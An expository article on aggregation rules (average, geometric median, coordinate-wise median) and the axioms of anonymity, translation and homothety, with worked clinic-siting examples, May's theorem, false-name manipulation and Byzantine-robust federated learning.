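# Anonymity, translation and homothety as axioms for aggregation rules

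## The setting, the three rules and the three axioms

An aggregation rule takes several reports, each a number or a list of numbers, and returns a single result of the same kind. For example, if three villages plan to share a clinic and each village council marks its preferred site on a map, a rule is needed to turn the three marks into one site. The standard candidates are the average, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median.

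Three symmetry requirements, or axioms, seem hard to reject. The site should not depend on which council made which mark (anonymity), on where the map's grid has its zero point (translation), or on whether the grid is in kilometres or miles (homothety, the geometric term for enlarging or shrinking a figure about a fixed centre). All three standard rules satisfy all three axioms, as long as the reports do not leave several sites tied for best. The axioms exclude many other rules, but they give no reason to choose among these three.

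The choice of rule can matter a good deal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Centers of Population for the 2020 Census* gives both a mean and a median centre for the country, in effect treating each resident's home as one report. The mean centre, a kind of average, lies near Hartville, Missouri. The median centre is a coordinate-wise median, because the north-south and east-west lines through it each split the population in half. MDWiki's *Median center of the United States population* places it in Gibson County, Indiana, across Illinois from the mean centre.

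### The three rules

There are n reports, x1, ..., xn. Each is a point in d-dimensional space, with d = 1 for a single number and d = 2 for a site on a map. The list (x1, ..., xn) is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function f that assigns to every profile one point f(x1, ..., xn) in the same space.

The average adds up the reports and divides by n:

average = (x1 + ... + xn) / n

It is also the point y that minimizes the sum of squared distances, ‖y − x1‖² + ... + ‖y − xn‖², where ‖y − x‖ is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between y and x.

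Dropping the squares gives the geometric median, the point y that minimises the sum ‖y − x1‖ + ... + ‖y − xn‖. Vardi and Zhang (2000), in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, illustrate it with a company choosing a site for a warehouse. The company makes one trip a day to each customer, the cost of each trip is proportional to its length, and the company wants the lowest total cost. They trace the problem back to Fermat in the early seventeenth century. Researchers in many fields have since studied it, mostly under new names, so the spatial median, the L1-median and the solution of the Fermat–Weber problem are all the geometric median.

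The coordinate-wise median sorts the first coordinates of all the reports and takes the middle value, then does the same for each of the other coordinates. It too minimises a sum, the total of the coordinate-by-coordinate distances to the reports. On a map, each distance is the kilometres east or west plus the kilometres north or south, which is how far a taxi drives on a street grid. *A new method for computing the projection median, its influence curve* traces the idea to Hayford and also calls it the vector of marginal medians. In one dimension, both medians reduce to the ordinary median.

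All three rules therefore choose the point with the smallest total penalty for distance from the reports, and they differ in how they set that penalty. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, use the same approach to define a mean and a median in any space that has a notion of distance, including spaces whose points are probability distributions and where adding up and dividing by n may have no obvious meaning.

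### A worked example

Suppose the councils mark the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), in kilometres east and north of a crossroads. Their average is ((0 + 1 + 2)/3, (0 + 2 + 1)/3) = (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is also (1, 1), because the first coordinates and the second coordinates both have the values 0, 1 and 2, whose median is 1.

That agreement depends on the particular numbers. If the third council had marked (5, 1), the average would have moved to (2, 1) and the coordinate-wise median would have stayed at (1, 1).

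The geometric median of the original three marks lies elsewhere, at about (1.211, 1.211); the exact value of each coordinate is 3/2 − √3/6. Each site wins on its own measure of cost:

| Site | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances | Sum of coordinate-by-coordinate distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 3.414 | 4 |
| (1.211, 1.211) | 4.268 | 3.346 | 4.423 |

The differences are small here, and the spread of the reports limits how large they can get. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the known bound that neither median lies further from the average than the root-mean-square distance of the reports from the average. For the three marks that distance is √(4/3), or about 1.155 km, and the geometric median is only 0.299 km from the average. The bound doesn't guarantee a small difference when one report is very far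 from the rest, because that report increases both the spread and the distance between the median and the average.

### The balance of pulls

Why does the geometric median end up north-east of (1, 1)? Imagine that each council ties a rope to the clinic and pulls it straight towards its own mark, and that every council pulls with a force of exactly one unit, however far away its mark is. A point y that does not coincide with any report is the geometric median exactly when the pulls cancel:

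(x1 − y)/‖x1 − y‖ + ... + (xn − y)/‖xn − y‖ = 0

Each term is an arrow of length one from y towards a report, the direction in which the distance to that report shrinks fastest. If the arrows did not sum to zero, moving y slightly in the direction of their sum would lower the total distance, so y could not minimise it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this a fairness principle, "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

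When the clinic is at (1, 1), the rope to the mark at (0, 0) pulls it with force (−0.707, −0.707), the rope to the mark at (1, 2) with force (0, 1) and the rope to the mark at (2, 1) with force (1, 0). These forces sum to (0.293, 0.293), so the clinic moves north-east. At (1.211, 1.211) the ropes meet at angles of 120 degrees and the forces cancel, so the clinic stays there.

Solving the same equation for y shows that the geometric median is an average of the reports, each weighted by one over its distance from y. Those distances depend on y, so Weiszfeld's algorithm (1937) starts from a guess and repeatedly recomputes the weighted average. Starting from (1, 1), the first step gives (1.108, 1.108), the second gives (1.166, 1.166), and later steps approach (1.211, 1.211). The average needs no iteration, since it is just the sum of the reports divided by their number.

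The equation is undefined when y coincides with a report, because an arrow from a point to itself has no direction. For this case, Vardi and Zhang state that a reported site is the geometric median if and only if the net pull of all the other reports is no larger than the number of reports at that site. If the marks are at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (−4, 1), the two outer marks pull on (0, 0) in nearly opposite directions. Their net pull is 0.485, which is less than the one report at (0, 0), so the clinic goes there. In the running example, the other two marks have a net pull of 1.897 on (0, 0), which is more than the one report there, so (0, 0) is not the geometric median. If at least half the councils propose the same site, that site is always a geometric median, because the net pull of the remaining reports cannot exceed the number of reports at that site.

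The other two rules also have balance conditions. For the average, each report pulls with a force equal to its distance from the result, so a report 100 km away pulls a hundred times as hard as a report 1 km away. For the coordinate-wise median, each report pulls one unit east or west and, separately, one unit north or south, with no pull in a coordinate where it agrees with the result.

### The three axioms

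Anonymity requires that for every reordering π of the reporters,

f(xπ(1), ..., xπ(n)) = f(x1, ..., xn)

A rule that always returns the first council's mark violates it.

The translation axiom requires that for every vector t,

f(x1 + t, ..., xn + t) = f(x1, ..., xn) + t

If every mark moves 10 km east, the clinic must too. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, reads the formula as a change of origin and points out that it excludes rules with a fixed landmark. One such rule counts the crossroads at (0, 0) as a fourth report and averages all four points. In the running example, it gives (0.75, 0.75). If every mark moves 10 km east, the axiom requires (10.75, 0.75), but the rule gives (8.25, 0.75) because the crossroads has not moved.

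The homothety axiom requires that for every centre c and every factor λ > 0,

f(c + λ(x1 − c), ..., c + λ(xn − c)) = c + λ(f(x1, ..., xn) − c)

If a rule already satisfies the translation axiom, it is enough to check the homothety axiom with the centre at the origin, where the formula becomes f(λx1, ..., λxn) = λf(x1, ..., xn). Jia calls this positive homogeneity. The factor λ has to be positive because a negative one would also flip the map through the centre, which would be an additional requirement.

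A rule can pass the first two axioms and fail this one. One such rule finds the coordinate-wise median and then averages all reports whose distance from it is at most 1, whatever the unit. In the running example, it drops (0, 0), which is 1.414 away from (1, 1), and returns (1.5, 1.5). If the unit is changed to two kilometres, the reports become (0, 0), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). All three are now within the limit, and the rule returns (0.5, 0.5). The old site is at (0.75, 0.75) in the new units, so the change of unit has moved the clinic.

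Many papers call the second and third axioms "invariance", but the exact word is "equivariance". A rule is equivariant if transforming the reports and then applying the rule gives the same point as applying the rule and then transforming the result. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues write this as F(g·x) = g·F(x), where g is the transformation, and count equivariance among the desirable properties of the usual rules. Invariance means that a quantity stays the same. Anonymity is an invariance in this sense, and so is the area of the triangle between the three marks, which does not change when the map is shifted. The site, however, should move with the marks. A rule that was literally invariant under translation would return the same site whether all the councils agreed on the crossroads or on a spot 10 km east of it. Even Bonnet-Weill and colleagues use both "translation equivariant" and "translation-invariant"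 for the same class of rules, and Jia lists "shift invariance" and "position invariance" as further names in related work, so the formula is the way to tell which property a paper means.

Here are the axioms at work on the running example, to three decimals:

| Reports | Average | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.211, 1.211) |
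| Reordered: (2, 1), (0, 0), (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.211, 1.211) |
| Shifted by (10, 0): (10, 0), (11, 2), (12, 1) | (11, 1) | (11, 1) | (11.211, 1.211) |
| Shifted, then doubled: (20, 0), (22, 4), (24, 2) | (22, 2) | (22, 2) | (22.423, 2.423) |

The ropes explain why the rule in the last column satisfies the three axioms. Reordering the councils does not change the set of ropes. A shift moves the marks and the clinic together, and doubling the map lengthens every rope without turning any of them, so pulls that cancelled before still cancel.

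### Where the list comes from

The grouping of these three rules with these three axioms comes from a 2021 paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, including Guerraoui and Hoang, which appeared in the proceedings of AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference, in April 2023. The paper is about how much a voter can gain by misreporting when the geometric median combines the votes, and its main application is machine learning from many users' data. The axioms are preliminaries, covered in Appendix A.3.

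One proposition there states that the order of the voters does not affect the average, the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median. The next states that all three are "invariant under translation and homothety", though its proof establishes equivariance. It also addresses rotations, under which the coordinate-wise median is not equivariant. Both propositions include the condition "assuming uniqueness", which is the condition on ties. The proofs are short because each rule minimises a sum of distances, or of squared distances for the average. Reordering the reports only reorders the terms. Shifting the reports and the candidate point together leaves the distances between them unchanged, and scaling them by λ multiplies the sum by λ, or by λ² for the average, so the minimising point shifts or scales with the reports.

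The axioms themselves are older. *The Mean* (2012) lists them for numbers on a line, under the names symmetry, translation invariance and homogeneity, as part of a search for axioms that characterise the mean. It then considers the median as an alternative, which also satisfies all three.

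## Anonymity and the objections to it

A proof of a few lines shows that the three standard rules are anonymous. It is harder to settle whether a rule should be anonymous, because reporters can differ in ways that affect how much to trust them.

### The proof, and rules that fail

Each of the three rules chooses the point with the lowest total penalty for distance from the reports, and applies the same penalty formula to every report. Swapping two reports therefore only reorders the terms of the sum, so the chosen point does not change.

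When several points minimise the total distance to the reports, the rule must choose among them in a way that preserves anonymity. With reports 0 and 1 on a line, every point from 0 to 1 is a minimiser, and reordering the reports leaves that interval unchanged. Picking the midpoint preserves anonymity, but picking the first reporter's report violates it because swapping the two reports changes the result.

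The proof fails as soon as one reporter's term counts for more than another's. Suppose councils A, B and C must place their clinic along a single road, and they propose the kilometre marks 0, 1 and 5. Then A and C exchange proposals:

| Rule | A = 0, B = 1, C = 5 | A = 5, B = 1, C = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator (always A's report) | 0 | 5 |
| Average with A's report counted twice | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| Median with A's report counted twice | 0.5 | 3 |
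| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

(With four values, the median here is the midpoint of the middle two.)

### What anonymity does not require

Anonymity is stronger than the absence of a dictator. The average that counts A twice has no dictator, since B and C can both move the result, but it isn't anonymous.

Anonymity is also separate from neutrality, which is about how a rule treats outcomes rather than people. In a choice between two options, neutrality means that the rule treats both alike. In the spatial voting model, it means equivariance under translations, rotations and reflections. The rule from the previous section that counts the crossroads as an extra report treats all councils alike but favours sites near the crossroads, so it is anonymous but not neutral.

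Anonymity also does not give everyone equal influence at every profile. If A, B and C report 0, 1 and 5, the median is 1. Raising B's report by 0.1 raises the median by 0.1, but raising A's or C's by the same amount has no effect. Under the average, each of these changes would raise the result by about 0.033. The median is still anonymous, because B's influence comes from reporting the middle value, and anyone else who reported it would have the same influence. The astronomer Schiaparelli required equal influence as a separate condition, which belongs with the case for the average.

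Under the geometric median, every report pulls on the result with the same force, but small changes to different reports can have very unequal effects. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a report's pull doesn't change when the report moves straight towards or away from the result, and that a sideways move turns the pull less the further away the report is. In the three-village example, the council at (0, 0) could move its mark to (−1, −1) and the clinic would stay at (1.211, 1.211), because the mark would move straight away from the clinic.

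### May's theorem

The classic use of the axiom is a theorem about majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered n people choosing between two options, x and y. In the notation of Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a vote is 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for indifference, and the group's decision takes one of the same three values. May's conditions are:

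- **Decisiveness:** every list of votes leads to exactly one decision.
- **Anonymity:** permuting the votes leaves the decision unchanged.
- **Neutrality:** reversing every vote reverses the decision.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if the decision is a tie or a win for x, and one person then changes their vote in x's favour, x wins.

Simple majority rule satisfies all four, and no other rule does. Anonymity means that the decision can depend only on how many people cast each kind of vote. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers and the rule declares x the winner. By neutrality, reversing every vote must make y the winner. But the reversal leaves the numbers on each side unchanged, so x must still win, which is a contradiction. Equal numbers therefore produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, x then wins with a lead of one vote, and repeating the step shows that x wins with any larger lead.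 Neutrality gives the same result for y.

Each of the four conditions is needed, and for each one Hansen lists a rule that fails it but satisfies the other three. Majority rule with one person's vote counted twice fails anonymity. A rule that chooses x if it gets more than two thirds of the votes, and y otherwise, fails neutrality, because y wins a six-to-four vote whichever option has the six. Requiring unanimity for either option, with a tie otherwise, fails positive responsiveness.

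May's theorem covers only two options, but a clinic can go in infinitely many places. Hansen reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that many methods, including plurality voting, satisfy May's conditions once there are three or more options. Comparing options in pairs by majority vote may not produce a winner, since x can beat y, y can beat z and z can beat x. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) uses Arrow's point to argue for plurality rule, on the grounds that May's conditions remain compelling with many options.

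On a line, majority rule does better. Duggan (2017), in *May's theorem in one dimension*, assumes that each voter has a favourite point, likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side, and is never indifferent between two points. He replaces positive responsiveness with the requirements that the group follow any unanimous preference and that its rankings be transitive, meaning free of cycles like the one above. With an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that meets these requirements together with anonymity and neutrality. It then chooses the median, at least when everyone prefers the nearer of two sites. With councils A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, A and B prefer a clinic at 1 to any site further right, and B and C prefer it to any site further left, so 1 wins every majority vote.

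### Two arguments for the axiom

One argument for anonymity is fairness. Nehama, Todo and Yokoo (2018), in *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs*, define it as treating voters equally in a strong sense, where the outcome depends on the ballots and not on who cast them. They point out that most voting systems achieve this physically, by pooling the paper ballots before counting so that nobody can tell who cast which.

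The other argument for anonymity is that a designer who knows nothing about the reporters beyond what they reported has no reason to give one report more weight because of who made it. This argument no longer holds once the designer knows something more about them, and the fairness argument is weaker when the reporters are thermometers or computers. Most objections to anonymity come from such cases.

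### Unequal expertise and unequal data

Suppose two instruments measure the same temperature with independent, unbiased errors, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 9. Their plain average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, so it would be better to use the first instrument alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, inversely proportional to the variances, reduce the variance to 0.9. An anonymous rule cannot use these weights, because its result cannot depend on which instrument produced which number.

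Differences in the amount of data raise the same problem, but here there is a good reply. Suppose A and B each took one measurement, C took eight, and they report their averages as 0, 1 and 5. The plain average of the reports is 2, and the average of all ten measurements is (0 + 1 + 8 × 5)/10 = 4.1. The second average weights the reporters unequally because it gives every measurement the same weight, so it satisfies anonymity among measurements rather than among reporters.

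More generally, each reporter can submit a pair (xi, wi), a value and its weight, and the rule can return

(w1x1 + ... + wnxn) / (w1 + ... + wn)

Permuting the pairs changes nothing. What the rule gives up is anonymity among the bare values.

For medians this repair is only approximate. If C's eight measurements are seven 2s and a 26, their average is 5, and counting that 5 eight times gives a weighted median of 5, while the median of the ten actual measurements is 2.

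The reply also depends on where the weights come from. A census can supply the population of each village, but expertise can't be counted that way, and reporters who state their own weights have a reason to exaggerate. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, make a similar complaint about schemes that reweight computers by reputation when they train a model together, because these schemes rely on all the computers to report correct statistics. It makes sense to use reliable weights where they exist, but without them, anonymity at least prevents anyone from gaining influence by overstating their own importance.

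### One person, several names

An anonymous rule ignores who made each report, so it treats three reports from one person the same as reports from three people. Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo (2011), in *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money*, give the example of three people at 1, 2 and 3, whose median is 2. If the person at 1 adds two invented people who also report 1, the list becomes 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and the median is 1. The geometric median has the same weakness, since any point given in at least half of the reports is a geometric median. False names can also shift the average, but they are hardly necessary, since the person at 1 can move it from 2 to 1 by reporting −2 under their own name.

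Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo call a rule false-name-proof if no reporter can bring the result closer to the point they want by using more than one name, or by lying under one. They find every rule on a line that is false-name-proof, anonymous and Pareto efficient. Pareto efficiency here means that the result never falls outside the range of the reports. Each such rule has a fixed number α. If α lies within the range of the reports, the result is α, and otherwise it is the report nearest to α. For α = 2.5 and reports 1, 2 and 3, the result is 2.5. Letting α go to minus or plus infinity gives the minimum or the maximum, but the median and the average are not among these rules.

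The translation axiom shortens the list further. A finite α stays fixed when all the reports shift together, so only the minimum and the maximum survive. The minimum is safe because extra names can only lower the result, and the only person who might want it as low as the lowest report already has it there. *Game of Coding* (2026), which studies how to combine reports from self-interested computers, relies on the similar property that only the largest and smallest reports affect the decision, so an adversary gains nothing by copying itself.

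The drawback is that the rule has to ignore how many people make each report. For example, the minimum of 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5 is 0, even though four of the five reports are 5. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) considers networks of possible sites and shows that any false-name-proof and Pareto-efficient rule is equivalent, as far as the participants' preferences go, to one that depends only on which sites have at least one report. On a rectangular grid with at least three rows and three columns, no anonymous rule is both false-name-proof and Pareto-efficient. Nehama and colleagues warn that where such rules do exist, they can place the facility extremely far from almost everyone.

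Giving up anonymity may help against false names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric method of scoring participants' reputations can withstand false names, while some asymmetric methods can. But an asymmetric method has to start with someone who is trusted more than the rest, and choosing that person takes knowledge from outside the reports.

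The better reply is to check identities before the count. Election officials verify that each voter is on the register and then accept a ballot with no name on it, so the procedure uses names but the aggregation rule does not. This works only if somebody can check identities. The same 2026 paper cites Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent attacks with false names except under unrealistic assumptions.

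A test with electronic health records shows how much depends on the check. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), false participants sent coordinated updates to a shared model. The coordinate-wise median withstood these updates when the false participants made up a third of participants. When they made up half, the median matched their values, and the resulting model gave every case the same score.

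### Near-duplicates without cheating

Duplicates can distort a result even when nobody intends harm. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) consider benchmarks that combine an AI model's scores on several tasks, with each task acting as a voter. They do not require anonymity among tasks, because some tasks are nearly copies of others and should share their weight.

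Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, two of them almost identical. One model scores 90, 90 and 60, and another scores 70, 70 and 90. The plain averages are 80 and 76.7, so the first model ranks higher. If the two similar tasks are counted as one, the averages are 75 and 80, and the second model ranks higher. Whoever assembles the benchmark could therefore reverse the ranking by including a near-copy of a task.

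Berriaud and Wattenhofer set the weights from the distances between tasks, which the designer must supply. Tasks in symmetric positions must receive equal weights, and tasks very close together must receive nearly equal weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer describe both conditions as reflecting principles of anonymity. Indeed, renaming the tasks changes nothing as long as each score keeps its task's position. The result changes only when scores are exchanged between tasks in different positions. As with the weighted average, the extra information is now in the report instead of the name.

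Even so, a group of close copies cannot always keep the total weight that the original task had alone, because this would conflict with the condition that close tasks receive nearly equal weights. For example, two tasks might have weight 1/2 each before one is replaced with three close copies. If two of the copies are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets about 1/4 and the other two about 1/8 each, although all three are almost in the same place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore require only that adding a copy leave distant tasks' weights almost unchanged.

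### Repeated rounds

When the same reporters report repeatedly, their names become informative. Suppose five weather stations report the error in a forecast every day, and the true error is always 0. Four stations are honest but noisy, and report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fifth is faulty and always reports +1, which looks normal on any single day. The median of the five reports is +1 with probability 11/16 and −1 otherwise, so over many days the medians average about 0.375 instead of the true 0.

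Someone who keeps track of the stations can do much better. After 100 days, each honest station's average is typically within about 0.1 of zero, while the faulty station's average is exactly 1. The median of these five averages has an expected value of about 0.03, and it approaches 0 with more days.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for machine learning. In each round, a number of computers, or workers, send a server their noisy estimates of how to improve a model, and the server combines them. A fraction δ of the workers may send anything at all. These bad workers can hide a small push within the noise of the honest estimates and repeat it every round. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if its output doesn't change when someone shuffles the workers' messages separately in each round. Every algorithm that uses only the current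 round has this property. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, and enough workers, there is a problem on which the expected error after t rounds is at least a constant times

δσ²/μ

where σ² bounds the variance of the honest estimates and μ measures how sharply the function that training minimises curves upwards. The bound doesn't shrink as t grows, so more training cannot remove the error.

This rules out a property stronger than anonymity, not anonymity itself. Anonymity over a whole history requires only that the result stay the same when the workers swap names once and keep the new names throughout. The median of the stations' long-run averages meets this requirement. It fails only when someone reshuffles the names every day, which destroys the record of who said what.

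The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose works in the same way. Each worker sends a running average of its own estimates, known as momentum:

new average = (1 − β) × new estimate + β × old average

The server then applies a robust rule, which can be anonymous, to these averages. With β close to 1, the honest workers' noise largely cancels and the repeated push stands out. In image classification tests with 25 workers, 5 or 11 of them attackers depending on the attack, momentum generally improved all the robust rules tested.

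Later work accepts the result but interprets it more narrowly. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites it as formal proof that robustness requires more than a new aggregation rule. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) cites it as a reason to use memory, but doesn't claim that memoryless algorithms fail on every problem. This reading is more accurate, because the theorem shows only that each such algorithm has a problem on which it fails. Momentum also has limits. According to *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), when honest workers hold different kinds of data, their running averages drift apart, which can weaken or even break the robust rule.

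Memory also helps only if names are stable. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different set of workers can be bad in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows that occasional changes are tolerable, with a method that keeps the convergence rate of the fixed case as long as the number of rounds with a change grows no faster than roughly the square root of the total number of rounds. A participant who can take a new name whenever the old one looks suspicious also defeats this defence, and Karimireddy and colleagues' answer is to register everyone beforehand, as in elections.

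## Translation and homothety, or independence of origin and unit

The translation and homothety axioms concern the scale on which everyone reports, whereas anonymity concerns who made each report. The usual argument for the two scale axioms is that a scale's zero and unit are conventions and should not affect the result. This argument works well for Celsius temperatures. But some scales have a real zero or fixed ends, and on those there can be good reasons to use a rule that violates the axioms.

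### Which scales have a conventional zero and unit

Suppose three thermometers read 10, 11 and 15 °C. Their average is 12 °C, or 53.6 °F. Converting the readings first gives 50, 51.8 and 59 °F, whose average is also 53.6 °F. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) uses temperature in this way to show when averaging has a meaning that doesn't depend on the scale. Half the average does depend on the scale, since it is 6 °C, or 42.8 °F, when calculated in Celsius and 26.8 °F when calculated in Fahrenheit.

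The conversion multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, so it changes the unit and the zero together. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls a scale on which both are conventional an interval scale, and puts the two axioms into one formula:

f(rx1 + s, ..., rxn + s) = r f(x1, ..., xn) + s for every r > 0 and every s

Mass is different, because zero kilograms means no mass in any unit. Marichal calls this a ratio scale. Only the unit is conventional, so the argument from conventions supports only the homothety axiom. The geometric mean, which multiplies the n reports and takes the n-th root, is a sensible rule here. For masses of 1, 2 and 4 kg it gives 2 kg, and in grams it gives 2,000. But if every mass grows by 10 kg, it gives 12.27 kg, while the translation axiom requires 12 kg.

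The two axioms are too weak for ordinal scales, where only the order of the numbers has meaning. Marichal's example is an air-quality index that runs from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent, where the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would do just as well. Suppose three inspectors grade one town 3, 3 and 3 and another 1, 2 and 5. The first town has the higher average, 3 against 2.67. With the alternative numbers the second town has the higher average, 10.33 against 8. The first town has the higher median on both scales.

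Dietrich and List make the same point about earthquakes. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale of severity were arbitrary, the average of several estimates would have no meaning independent of that choice. For example, magnitudes 5 and 7 average to 6, but if each step of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, averaging the ground motions gives a magnitude of about 6.7.

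### The proof for the three rules

Let T be the map that sends each point z to λz + t, with λ > 0. For any candidate result y and any report xi,

‖T(y) − T(xi)‖ = ‖λy + t − λxi − t‖ = λ‖y − xi‖

The shift t cancels and the factor λ comes out, and the same holds for the street-grid distance that defines the coordinate-wise median. The map T therefore multiplies every candidate's total penalty by the same positive number, so if y was the best point before applying T, T(y) is the best point afterward. Setting λ = 1 gives the translation axiom, and setting t = 0 gives scaling about the origin.

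In this proof, the shift cancels for any penalty that depends only on the difference y − xi, but the scaling factor comes out as a constant multiple only when the penalty is a power of the distance, such as the distance itself or its square. A penalty that changes shape at some fixed distance therefore gives a rule that satisfies the translation axiom but usually violates the homothety axiom.

### From one centre to every centre

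For a rule that satisfies the translation axiom, scaling about zero is the only case to check, because scaling about any other centre c amounts to scaling about zero and then shifting by (1 − λ)c:

f(λx1 + (1 − λ)c, ..., λxn + (1 − λ)c) = λf(x1, ..., xn) + (1 − λ)c = c + λ(f(x1, ..., xn) − c)

In the other direction, the homothety axiom implies the translation axiom if it covers all centres. Halving every report about zero and then doubling the result about c takes a report x to x/2 and then to c + 2(x/2 − c) = x − c, which is a shift by −c. A rule that follows every homothety must therefore follow every shift. The two axioms are separate conditions only when the homothety axiom is limited to scaling from one fixed centre, usually zero, and this is the version to use when asking whether a rule can satisfy one and fail the other.

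Translation and homothety together imply unanimity, meaning that if all reports are equal, the result is that common report. Marichal, Mathonet and Tousset (1997) give a short proof in *Characterization of Some Aggregation Functions Stable for Positive Linear Transformations*. If every report is 0, doubling them changes nothing, so f(0, ..., 0) = 2f(0, ..., 0), and the result must be 0. Adding a to every report then gives f(a, ..., a) = a.

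Neither condition alone guarantees that a rule returns the common value when everyone reports the same number. The average plus 1 satisfies the translation axiom but returns 5 when everyone reports 4. Half the average scales correctly about zero but returns 2 for the same reports.

Unanimity also does not guarantee that the result lies between the smallest and largest reports when they differ. For example, the rule that adds the gap between the largest and smallest reports to the largest report satisfies both axioms, but gives 10 for the reports 0, 1 and 5. Marichal and colleagues show that this cannot happen under the further condition that raising a report never lowers the result.

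### Rules that fail

The three councils report proposals at kilometres 0, 1 and 5 along a road. Under a rule that satisfies both axioms, the result must rise by 10 when every report rises by 10, and double when every report doubles.

| Rule | 0, 1, 5 | Shifted: 10, 11, 15 | Doubled: 0, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Half the average | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the average exponential | 3.926 | 13.926 | 8.902 |
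| Huber's estimator, threshold 2 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 2 |
| Average after clipping to distance 3 from zero | 1.333 | 3 | 1.667 |

Half the average passes the doubling test and fails the shift, since it moves only 5 km when every report moves 10.

The next rule in the table is log((e^x1 + ... + e^xn)/n). It satisfies the translation axiom because adding t to every report multiplies each exponential by e^t, and the logarithm turns that factor back into + t. It fails the homothety axiom because scaling up the numbers gives the largest reports more weight. The same three proposals give a site at 4.451 km when the unit is half a kilometre, and at 3.196 km when it is two kilometres. The site approaches the maximum, 5 km, as the unit shrinks, and the average, 2 km, as it grows.

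Finance uses this formula to measure risk, with an expected value in place of the average and a parameter θ > 0 that sets how strongly large losses count. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) shows that a loss with a standard normal distribution has risk θ/2 and that λ times that loss has risk θλ²/2, so doubling a holding quadruples its risk. An investor who fears ruin may well want that, so the failure of homothety is a deliberate choice here.

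Huber's estimator is a compromise between the average and the median. Each report pulls on the result with a force equal to its distance from the result, as under the average, but the force cannot exceed a threshold k. For reports of 0, 1 and 5 km and k = 2, the result is 1.5 km, because the reports at 0 and 1 pull down with forces 1.5 and 0.5, and the report at 5 pulls up with the maximum force of 2. If the reports are expressed in half-kilometres and k is still 2, the result is 2 units, or 1 km, which is the median. In two-kilometre units, it is 1 unit, or 2 km, which is the average. Changing only the unit can therefore make the estimator return either the median or the average of the same reports.

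The usual remedy is to take the threshold from the data. In R Documentation's *Safe (generalized) Huber M-Estimator of Location*, the default threshold is 1.5 times an estimate of the standard deviation. That estimate is based on the median distance of the reports from their median. For the reports 0, 1 and 5, the median distance is 1, the estimate is 1.483 and the threshold is 2.224, so the result is 1.612. Doubling the reports doubles the threshold, and the result also doubles, to 3.224, as the axiom requires.

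Clipping to a fixed ball fails both tests. It leaves a vector x alone if its length is at most C, and otherwise shortens it to length C:

clip(x) = min(1, C/‖x‖) x

In the table, C is 3. The shift by 10 puts all three reports outside the ball, so the rule returns 3 even though every report is at least 10. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping with any fixed C destroys the guarantee of a robust rule applied afterwards. The guarantee bounds the error by the spread of the honest reports. If the honest reporters all agree on a point outside the ball, their spread is zero, but clipping still moves the result away from that point.

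Jia considers strategyproof rules, under which no reporter can bring the result closer to the point they want by reporting a different one. For these rules, unanimity and the translation axiom together imply correct scaling about zero. The logarithm of the average exponential satisfies both conditions but does not scale correctly, so it cannot be strategyproof.

### Real zeros and real lengths

The argument from conventions does not exclude rules that depend on a real length or place. Suppose the councils choose Huber's estimator with a threshold of 2 km because people will walk no further than that to a clinic. Someone who redraws the map in miles would write the threshold as 1.24 miles, and the clinic would stay where it was. Likewise, under the rule that counts the crossroads as an extra report, moving the grid's zero point does not move the clinic, provided that whoever moves it also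 updates the coordinates of the crossroads.

So the axioms exclude more than dependence on notation. The translation axiom also excludes rules that depend on a fixed landmark, and the homothety axiom excludes rules that treat a particular length as special. Jia therefore defends the translation axiom only for problems with no externally distinguished location. A council that wants the clinic near the only paved road can accept that the choice of origin is a convention and still reject the translation axiom.

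A real zero can also stand for "no information". In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) consider platforms where people score a huge number of items, most of which get very few votes. If an item's only voter is malicious, both the average and the median of its votes equal that voter's score. They therefore want L-Lipschitz resilience, which means that removing any one voter changes an item's score by at most L.

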